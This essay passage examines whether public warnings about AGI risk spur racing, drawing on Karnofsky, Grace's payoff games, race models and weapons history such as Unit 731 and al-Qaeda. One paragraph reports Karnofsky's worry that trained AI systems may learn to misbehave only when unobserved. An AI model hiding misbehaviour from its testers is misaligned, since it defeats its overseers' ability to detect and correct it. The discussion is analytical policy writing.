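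She also thinks people are easier to convince than her colleagues suppose. The median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing the risk with strangers, including a driver in Santiago and a makeup artist who had an extended rant of her own. *The Social Alignment Problem*, a LessWrong post, similarly describes exhausting arguments with technology enthusiasts on Twitter, followed by conversations with non-technical friends, who agreed at once and even finished some of the arguments. These are anecdotes about friendly conversations, and a driver can agree with a passenger without giving anything up, but they are evidence against the idea that only an intellectual elite can follow the argument.

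The people who most need convincing are harder to convince. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says he thinks too many of the players in the AI race don't want to slow down. Many don't believe in the risks, and he suspects others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business of all time. He therefore rejects the common view that the race is a coordination failure, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first.

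The second step of Grace's argument fails for disbelievers, though better information might still convince them. The first step fails for gamblers, who consider the attempt worth making, and telling them the odds again won't help. Disbelief is also more likely with AI than with sand. Sand is unpleasant from the first mouthful, but each new AI system may be useful and profitable until one of them is disastrous, so a builder's own experience keeps giving him reason to think the warning is wrong.

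Well-informed rivals may also race out of fear. In a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*, which he quoted under Tomasik's post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the economist James Miller wrote that countries might realise haste could destroy the world and desperately want an agreement, yet still be trapped because each would gain by cheating. Another participant doubted that any surveillance could catch a secret project that needed only a few programmers in a few rooms, though the enormous computing needs of today's leading systems make that worry less pressing. Grace disputes that the real situation has the structure of such a trap, and uses simple payoff games to show why.

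Nobody in these discussions could say whether informed governments would race or cooperate. In *AGI and mainstream culture*, a LessWrong thread prompted by two episodes of *Doctor Who*, one participant feared that AGI would set off an arms race once the public stopped finding it laughable. Another asked how anyone knew that top politicians who were aware of AGI would race rather than cooperate internationally. The first cited the nuclear arms race, and the second replied that this was a sample of one.

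So Grace's argument works best if the danger to the builder is both large and easy to demonstrate. The people who build AGI are the optimists, and they can dispute a warning as long as experts disagree about the size of the danger.

### A warning adds most to the smaller group

According to the forum reply, so many people already care about AI that a few more hardly matter. This argument can be made more precise. If what matters is the ratio of safety work to capabilities work, a warning helps whenever safety's share of the new effort it attracts is greater than safety's share of existing effort.

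A warning can easily pass this test even if most of the money it attracts goes to capabilities. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* contrasts the $50 million spent on safety in 2020 with "billions" spent on advancing capabilities. If we take that to mean $5 billion, safety spending was 1% of capabilities spending. If a warning then attracted $100 million, with $2 million going to safety and the rest to capabilities, the ratio would rise to 1.02%, and by this measure the warning would have done good.

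But it also put $98 million into making AI more powerful, and few of the people who gave such warnings would call that a success. The ratio is a poor measure if safety researchers need a certain number of years however much the builders spend, or if $98 million is enough to found a laboratory that changes the pace of the field. The proportion argument is therefore convincing for ordinary listeners, who will mostly add a little interest to a subject that already has plenty, but much weaker for a rich listener who had never thought about AGI.

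One reply in the *Doctor Who* thread is that people who warn about AGI are mostly trying to spread awareness of the risk, not of the capability. This describes their intentions, which may differ from what listeners take in. In another reply, a participant doubted that the forum's members could affect public opinion about AI at all, and thought that worrying about it was fantasy. If that was true, their warnings could hardly have started an arms race or produced restraint.

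### Choosing what to say

People who want neither silence nor a public campaign can choose their audience or their words. A commenter on *Expanding the number of people aware of (and ideally, working on) the alignment problem is a high-leverage activity*, another forum post, was happy for people to tell close friends but wanted them to be very hesitant about telling the general public. An earlier passage in the discussion suggests why: learning enough about AI safety to care took some effort, and that effort acted as a filter.

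Karnofsky puts more weight on the words. He asks communicators to leave people able to hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth, which is much harder than getting them to nod along to "AI safety is important". The messages he distrusts in isolation, that powerful AI is coming soon or that it is somehow dangerous, fail this test. He would rather people spread these:

- Misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans, including the people who built it.
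- AI systems could behave deceptively, so evidence that they are safe might mislead.
- AI projects should demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it.
- Research on aligning AI is good for society and deserves admiration.
- Companies and governments may need to act in unusual ways, such as spending more on safety than the market rewards.
- The world isn't ready for what may be coming.

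The message that AGI could endanger its own builders matters most for the attention hazard, because it gives even people who want their own side to win a reason to go slowly and work with others. Films have made the idea familiar, perhaps too familiar, and Karnofsky finds that people balk at its science-fiction feel. He wants more explanations of how a system could end up with dangerous goals, because without them the concern sounds like naively treating machines as people.

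The message about deception is for a later stage. Karnofsky fears that a few alarming incidents will cause widespread worry, that companies will then train their systems to stop misbehaving, and that everyone will relax as the incidents become rarer. But the training may only have taught the systems to misbehave when nobody would notice or when nobody could stop them. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who hid his doping so well that he looked unusually clean. A builder who understands this will trust his own safety tests less. That is useful because the chance of losing control is the factor he is most likely to underestimate when deciding whether to go ahead.

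Karnofsky had to decide how to apply all this to his own series, whose main claim was close to the message that powerful AI is coming soon. He thought people needed that claim in order to do helpful work, and he also wanted critics to tell him what he had got wrong. He took four precautions:

- He put a "century" in the title, expecting so long a time frame to excite the people he worried about less than the people he wanted to reach.
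- He raised misaligned AI in two pieces before he discussed how soon powerful AI might come, and he wrote at length about the danger of overemphasizing competition.
- He ended the series with a piece against being too eager to act.
- He promoted it passively. He accepted invitations to podcasts, for example, but didn't seek them out, because he expected people who came to him to treat the ideas with more care.

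These measures are sensible, and they show that a writer can do something about the hazard besides keeping quiet. It's unclear whether they worked. Karnofsky doesn't claim to have got all the tradeoffs right, and an author can't easily find out which readers went on to start companies. The passive promotion must also have kept the series from some readers who would have understood it well.

To choose words by their effect, somebody has to measure that effect. In May 2017 a LessWrong member complained that charities were working on alignment theory and clear thinking, but that no organisation was devoted to making and testing a communication strategy. whpearson (2017), in *On-line google hangout on approaches to communication around agi risk*, invited readers to discuss the problem online. Nothing came of the meeting. One person who had meant to attend forgot to put it in the calendar, and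 the organiser had no concrete plans for another meeting.

### When the careful half gets lost

A careful message can become less careful as it reaches the public, because journalists need headlines and people repeat the part they remember. One forum commenter argued that researchers, investors and governments already knew about the problem, and that involving the public would only poison and simplify the discussion. Karnofsky advises favoring repeated communication with people who know you over "viral blasts". This helps with the first listener, but the speaker still can't control what that listener tells other people.

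Grace argues, more boldly, that a garbled worry may be good enough. Obstructing a complicated activity takes much less understanding than making it run well. Ignorant regulators slow things down every day, usually without meaning to, and public dislike has seriously held back genetic engineering, though few who dislike it could explain how it works. If the aim is to slow AI in general, the public doesn't have to fear it for exactly the right reasons.

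This is a good reply about listeners who remember that AI is bad, but it doesn't address those who remember only that AI is powerful, and they create the attention hazard. A voter with a confused fear of robots may support a clumsy law that slows everybody down, while an investor with an equally confused idea of superintelligence may fund a laboratory. The reply is also little help to anyone who wants a specific law, such as a requirement to prove safety before deployment, because support for a specific law does require understanding.

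Some writers think the tone decides whether a simplified warning does harm. Freitas-Groff (2017) wrote in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* that careful, friendly outreach needn't polarize people, and that even poor explanations could still be worthwhile. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the loudest warnings of 2023 and 2024 came from sensationalist voices on social media, who used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was inevitable, and says that by 2025–2026 the opportunity in AI, rather than the risk, was driving many political decisions. But his company sells AI, and investment in AI had also grown enormously by then, which would have turned politicians towards the opportunity anyway.

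Nate Soares of MIRI gives nearly the opposite advice in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that more people should say what they actually believe about the danger, "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. Listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the concern teaches them to think it shameful. One reader who recommended the post regretted past caution and blamed it partly on the prevailing advice to be careful. The case for silence tends to leave out that worrying about attention hazards is most likely to hold back conscientious people, who might have explained the danger best.

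The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book from the same year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds up unusually well to simplification. Even a headline that quotes only the title tells readers that the builder dies too. But the title leaves out all doubt, so a writer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% couldn't honestly use it. The accurate version for that writer, "if anyone builds it, there is a one in ten chance that everyone dies", would leave plenty of hope for someone willing to gamble. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode, discusses the book's argument and how the United States, China and other countries could band together to stop superintelligence.

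Careful wording can also fail to move anyone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too, can rally only so many people. Talk of rapid progress may now put people off for a different reason. A commenter on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* reports that office workers hear it as the sort of thing their deluded boss says after buying everyone a chatbot subscription and raising their targets. The message that once risked recruiting builders mostly irritates that audience, though it may still have its earlier effect on their bosses.

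### Karnofsky's later view of backfire

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky doubted that anyone in the field could be confident of doing good. The 80,000 Hours host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a person could now find a well-defined AI safety project that was 60% likely to help, or whether the odds were still closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky saw only somewhat more clarity than ten years earlier, and he put the odds below 51 to 49, just slightly above even. Research might give people false confidence in a method that later fails, or help someone seize power. A safety advocate might do great work and still cause net harm by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time.

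He was talking about all kinds of safety work and their effects on the whole future of humanity. He agreed that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope gets smaller. He also thought that doing far more of everything would probably have better odds than 51 to 49, because individual mistakes would partly cancel out. If 101 people each independently have a 51% chance of helping, and their effects are equal in size, the group has about a 58% chance of doing more good than harm. With 10,001 people, the chance is about 98%.

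This is encouraging for a field whose members try many different things, but less so for public warnings, which tend to resemble one another. If opening a warning with AI's power leads listeners to build it, then all warnings that open that way share the same fault, and adding more of them won't cancel it out.

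## What a listener should conclude from the warning

The builder's calculation described earlier weighed the prize against the chance of losing control but left out rivals. The right conclusion from a warning also depends on whether the listener expects someone else to build AGI if he doesn't. Grace includes rivals in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, using three small games.

### Three games for two players

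In each game, two players decide whether to build. Each owns things worth 10 units, and building costs 1.

- Arms race: a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each has wasted 1.
- Suicide race: if anyone builds, both players lose everything, and whoever built also loses the cost of building.
- Safety-or-suicide race: if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose everything. If they survive, the rules of the arms race apply. Grace sets the chance of destruction at 50%.

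These are the payoffs to one player:

| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the rival does. It gives a player 9 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival does. Both players therefore build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and people who call AI an arms race usually mean something like it.

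In the suicide race, building is worse whatever the rival does, so a rival's project is no reason to start one. In the safety-or-suicide race, each player does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, holding back gives a payoff of 0 and building gives −1. If the rival builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10.

Grace argues that people who worry about AI destroying the world shouldn't assume they are in an arms race. The games also help explain attention hazards, because a warning can change which game a listener thinks he is in.

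### The thresholds

Let *p* be the chance that building destroys everybody (the earlier calculation called it *q*). Someone who builds alone pays 1, gains 10 if all goes well and loses 10 if it doesn't, so he expects

10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*

This is positive when *p* is below 0.45.

If the rival is building, a player who stays out gets −10 either way, because he loses everything to the rival or to the disaster. A player who joins in gets −1 − 10*p*, because two surviving builders are level and neither can rob the other. Joining is therefore better when *p* is below 0.9. Put together:

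- When *p* is below 0.45, building always pays.
- When *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, each player should do whatever he expects the other to do.
- When *p* is above 0.9, neither should build.

Grace works out only the case where the odds of destruction are 50%. She notes that the situation becomes an arms race again if the odds are very low, and a suicide race again if they are very high. The exact thresholds depend on her payoffs, which she says are made up.

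An agreement not to build is much easier to keep in the middle range than below it. At *p* = 0.3, two players who both build get −4 each, so they would agree to stop, but either could then gain 3 by cheating. At *p* = 0.6, a player who cheated would lose 3, so each only needs to believe that the other will keep the agreement.

### One listener and several warnings

In an invented example that uses Grace's rules, a minister who has hardly thought about AGI assumes that the winner would take 0.5 from the loser and that nothing could go badly wrong. He won't build, because he would be spending 1 to win or protect 0.5. Then a warning raises his estimate of the prize to 10. Whether he builds now depends on how the warning changes his estimate of the danger.

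| What the minister believes | He builds alone | He joins a rival | He stays out while a rival builds | His best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 0.5, no danger | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Don't build |
| Prize 10, no danger | 9 | −1 | −10 | Build |
| Prize 10, *p* = 0.3 | 3 | −4 | −10 | Build |
| Prize 10, *p* = 0.6 | −3 | −7 | −10 | Copy the rival |
| Prize 10, *p* = 0.95 | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Don't build |

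After the warning that raises *p* to 0.3, the minister believes that AGI has almost a one in three chance of killing everyone. He builds it anyway, although he would have left it alone if nobody had warned him. He understood the warning, but it also raised his estimate of the prize twentyfold, and the danger wasn't large enough to cancel that out. If the warning had raised *p* to 0.95, the prize would have looked just as large to him, but he wouldn't have built AGI.

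So the warner has to raise the listener's estimate of the danger past a threshold, and raising it part of the way may achieve nothing. The minister who thinks there is a 30% chance of disaster makes the same choice as the minister who thinks there is no chance. Karnofsky's friend, who heard about the power and missed the danger, is in the second row of the table, and a moderately good explanation of the danger would only move him to the third.

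At *p* = 0.6, the minister's best choice depends on what else he has heard. If the warning mentions, as most now do, that several companies are already trying to build AGI, then building it becomes his best choice.

### When a worse disaster doesn't deter

Grace's games treat conquest and extinction as equally bad, which few people would accept. She admits that extinction costs far more than ten times what it costs to build AI. More generally, with *V* for the prize, *D* for the loss in a disaster and *C* for the cost, as in the earlier calculation, it pays to build:

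- alone, if *p* < (*V* − *C*) / (*V* + *D*)
- against a rival who is building, if *p* < 1 − *C* / *V*

If the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 10, the threshold for building alone falls from 45% to about 8%. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold is below 1%. This is good news for people who warn about extinction, because even the 5–10% chance that the median surveyed researcher gave might be enough to stop a lone builder.

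But *D* doesn't appear in the condition for joining a rival. If the rival is going to build anyway, the listener faces the same chance of disaster whether he joins or not, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect his choice. He should join at any *p* below 90%.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model, where each player chooses when to deploy AGI. Tan describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. Tan also expects that a smaller AI disaster would not frighten anyone into stopping, because the winner would still take everything.

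Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players decide before a race begins, whereas Tan's are already in one. Grace's game contains both situations. Warnings about extinction should therefore have deterred people most when hardly anyone was building AGI, and they work less well on a listener who thinks the race has already begun.

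The cancellation also assumes that joining a race doesn't make it more dangerous, which may be false. If joining does add danger, *D* matters again. Suppose that *p* is 0.3 with one builder and that a disaster means a loss of 100. Joining is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of disaster by less than 6 percentage points. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing adds danger because it leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from safety research.

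Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country which holds back does reduce the danger. In their model two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing to make it safe. A pausing state can still win, and then there is no catastrophe. With evenly matched states and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas give two thresholds for the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win:

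- Above about 1.6, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each state will pause even if the other races.

These figures assume that a small lead usually decides the race. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues take this to show that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. If they are right, a warning does some harm just by convincing people that superintelligence can be built, and it has to make losing control look much worse to compensate. But somebody always wins in their formulas, so the uncertainty is about who wins, which is only a rough stand-in for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

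The paper concludes that a moratorium may be more in states' self-interest than people assume. It is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a result much like Grace's for two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The firms care only about profits, and a disaster hurts them only by ending those profits. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and danger appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A race is the only stable outcome when risk is low, the firms keep to the pace of safety knowledge when risk is high, and both outcomes are stable in between.

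In one of their examples from the middle range, two firms that start level each get about 0.34 if they race forever and 0.40 if they both keep to a safe pace, so each would rather they both slowed down. But a leader that slows down for a rival that never will gets slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

High danger deters racing in this model, unlike in Tan's, because the leader alone determines how far technology gets ahead of safety, so its restraint makes everyone safer. But even in the pattern where firms keep to a safe pace, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. Someone who joins the race because of a warning will nearly always start behind, so a danger that restrains the leader may not restrain them.

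How a latecomer behaves may depend on how capable it is and how hostile the competition is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe, and finds that a laggard that isn't very capable holds back unless it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the less reassuring result in its title, but that result came from exploratory analysis. The players also risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a disaster that hit everyone.

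### Listeners who do the sum differently

If the minister hears 0.6 but thinks his own engineers are good enough to halve the risk, he is back at 0.3 and builds.

The minister may also care less about the disaster than the warner does. Grace suggests that some builders might value a shot at scientific success above a large part of the future, especially if the harm would come later. If the minister puts his own loss in a disaster at 2 instead of 10, the threshold for building alone rises from 45% to 75%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides this neglect into impatience about the future and disregard for harm to others, and adds the contest for the prize as a third reason to race.

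Someone who takes the danger seriously can still fear a rival more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In Grace's game they would accept a risk of up to 90%, but that figure assumes that a defeated country loses everything it has. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If the minister puts the loss from conquest at 5, he should join a rival in racing only when *p* is below 80%, and if he puts it at 1 or less, he should never join. Someone who gives the warning and fears a race might therefore do some good by arguing that a country could survive losing it.

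Grace describes arguing about this with friends. They say that if there is even a small chance of surviving, and their side would do a little better with the result, then racing is worthwhile because the whole future is at stake. She answers that foreigners with a vast intelligence at their disposal would probably build something about as good. Her friends reply that the other side might be more foolish, or might permanently lock in a badly thought-out version of its values. She decides she needs to work through the argument on paper.

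The spreadsheet she then made gives each player another option, safety research, which partly protects the rival as well. In one of her scenarios:

1. Misaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
2. The rival puts everything into speed, and would handle success slightly worse than you would.
3. If you put everything into safety, your chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero.
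4. Half of your safety work carries over to the rival.

In Grace's model, you should put everything into safety rather than racing, even against a reckless rival. Your safety work gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely yourself. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and its answer could change with different numbers. Still, it shows that a listener who believes AGI is both powerful and dangerous can do something other than build it or stand aside. That option only helps if he knows about it and trusts the rival to use what he finds.

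### Racing to the precipice

A warning can also affect what builders know about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, studied this with a model of several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
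3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by taking more risks.

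Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*.
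- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, a disaster becomes more likely by the same small amount.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

They then let the teams know more. With full enmity and *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

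| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because they can tell when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to skimp on safety to have a chance. A leader who sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay in front. A team that doesn't know its position might already be ahead, so it has less reason to take a risk.

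Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. They also found that less enmity always reduces the danger. In the two-team case, halving it lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23% when both teams know everything. Full knowledge can also be safer than partial knowledge. When enmity and *μ* are both 0.5, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster if they know everything, compared with 78% if each knows only its own strength.

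The result concerns knowledge of how capable each team is, so it is not an argument for keeping quiet about AGI. Every team in the model already knows how valuable the prize is and is trying to win it. A speech about AGI's importance could affect these teams only if it also revealed who was ahead, for instance by quoting a company's unpublished results.

In the model, an attention hazard would change the number of teams, which Armstrong and colleagues fix in advance. If a warning increased the number from two to five, the chance of disaster would rise in every row of the table. But more teams can lower the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the weak teams take the risks and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

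### Later models of what rivals know

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a parameter, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is low, a weaker state may win by chance, so cutting corners gives a state less advantage.

This changes the result about information, because full knowledge is now more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Below that, full knowledge is safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart in strength compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when they learn that they are close. States that know no one's strength, including their own, are still never in more danger than states that know only their own.

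One of their examples is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have eased the rivalry. But openness does harm when a lead is much more decisive than it was with missiles, and a lead in AGI may be.

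More recent models account for whether rivals can see each other slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest systems for a while before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by breaking an agreement to go slowly before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of risk, the agreement fails once the delay is too long.

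A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop only once. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. They always do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Transparency mostly helps, but when trust is moderate, a small increase in transparency can backfire by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

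*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. So the finding that information makes races more dangerous holds only for some kinds of information in some kinds of race, and none of these models supports a general rule of secrecy.

### Is AI a race?

Since a listener's best choice can depend on whether others are building, people giving the warning need to describe the competition carefully. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, returns to her claim that AI isn't clearly an arms race. People find this hard to accept because the companies are visibly going fast and say they are racing. She compares the companies to champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but playing it well won't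 win them anything.

Her main image is of several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. That other cities are pulling in horses isn't a good enough reason to put the biggest one in your own town square.

The image clearly separates what people are doing from what is in their interest, but it makes restraint look better than Grace's own game does. A city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it, whereas if a country refuses to build AGI, its people could still be killed by a neighbour's AGI. In the 2022 game, seeing the rival build *is* a reason to build whenever *p* is below 0.9.

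A more hopeful possibility is that the builders all stop together, and Grace (2026) asks in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly would prevent this. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge danger, and they are rich, powerful and clever. She doubts that they have tried very hard to coordinate, and wonders whether they haven't involved China's leader because none of them has his phone number.

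Grace leaves the difficulties of verification to others. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but pointed to those difficulties, saying that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If both men meant what they said, they believe they are in the middle range of Grace's game, where each side should stop if the other does. Karnofsky, however, doubts that enough of the other players want to stop.

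A listener who hears only that everyone is racing to build AGI has a reason to join in. If he also hears that some of the leaders say they would stop together, he has a reason to find out whether they mean it before he spends any money.

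## What silence and warnings did with earlier weapons

People who debate attention hazards often cite the history of weapons, where warnings reached governments and armed groups that could act on them. Lewis and colleagues give two of the best-known cases. They write that when the Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan learned that those powers thought the weapons useful and developed its own. They also write that American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. They state both claims as fact, but the evidence for the second is much better.

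### Shiro Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to the usual account, when the Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii learned of the ban, he reasoned that diplomats wouldn't prohibit a weapon that didn't work, and began lobbying his superiors for a biological weapons programme. He went on to lead Unit 731, a secret organisation in occupied Manchuria that developed these weapons and experimented on prisoners.

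The story may be true, but there is little evidence for it. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, introduces it with "It is said" and names no source, although he had studied the subject for thirty years. Lewis and colleagues cite Carus (2017), who reviews which countries had such programmes in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* and acknowledges that there is little open evidence about them. A historian would want a letter, a diary or a colleague's testimony to confirm what one officer thought in 1925, but the Japanese authorities destroyed many of the records after the surrender.

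Ishii had other reasons to be interested. The idea wasn't new, since German agents had used biological sabotage in the First World War. He spent two years visiting American and European research facilities before the army set up his laboratory in 1932. He was an ultranationalist, and promoting the weapons advanced his career. The Protocol may have given him the idea, or it may have given him a good argument for persuading generals, much as Ovadya and Whittlestone's scammer wanted help persuading his boss.

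If he did take the ban as proof that biological weapons worked, he read too much into it. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the Geneva conference was about the arms trade. The United States proposed banning the export of gas for use in war, France suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland proposed extending that to bacteria. Armies had used gas on a huge scale a few years earlier, but nobody had comparable experience of biological weapons, so their inclusion in the treaty was poor evidence of what they could do.

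Ishii's network had a staff of 10,045 by the end of 1939, and Johnson (2021) estimates that it experimented on and killed thousands of people. An attack on the Chinese city of Ningbo in 1940 killed 106 people, but Tsuneishi judges it a military failure, given the risk the bombers took. A few months later Ishii admitted to his superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had thought. In a 1942 campaign, Japan's biological weapons caused more than 10,000 casualties among its own soldiers, including over 1,700 deaths. The army's general staff then lost all confidence in the weapons.

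So even if the story is true, the ban prompted a man to try to build a weapon, but he never got the one he wanted. He still committed terrible crimes in the attempt, and anyone deciding whether to issue a warning has to consider such crimes as well as the chance that the builder succeeds.

The Protocol also did some good. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it left states free to acquire and stockpile the weapons. But by making their use illegitimate, it laid the foundations for the complete bans that followed decades later. A critic of the 1925 diplomats would have to show that silence could have led to those bans too.

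### The al-Qaeda message

In one document, an al-Qaeda leader appears to describe an attention hazard. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. Despite the danger of these weapons, he wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies, he explained, had kept voicing the worry that people could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get.

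René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. It comes from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. The seller claimed they had been stolen from Atif's office. This provenance is weak, but other finds support the message's authenticity. Near Kandahar, searchers found a laboratory under construction and letters to al-Zawahiri from a scientist working on the programme. Al-Zawahiri was also writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to pretend.

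The message is strong evidence of how al-Zawahiri remembered the matter. It is weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have left such weapons alone:

- Pita and Gunaratna write that the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction.
- George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas.
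- Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty, and Harmouch (2026) treats the group's programmes as the result of a longstanding ambition.

These accounts are compatible. Al-Qaeda may have wanted some weapon of mass destruction for years, and American warnings may have directed it to biology, which would be an example of Bostrom's search argument. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning may have been one from November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound package of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the package allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

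Al-Zawahiri had got the idea from his enemies that the weapons were powerful and easy to make. They proved hard to make, at least for al-Qaeda. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain what he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The scientist who replaced him had only a bachelor's degree, and the group had to abandon its laboratory after the invasion. Pita and Gunaratna don't describe either man producing a usable weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and technical resources, and its biological attacks also failed.

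An official who wants money for defence is tempted to say that an attack would be cheap and simple, because that makes the threat seem closer. But the same claim leads a potential builder to expect a higher chance of success at a lower cost, so it may attract people who could never have afforded a difficult weapon. People who warn about AGI rarely say it would be cheap.

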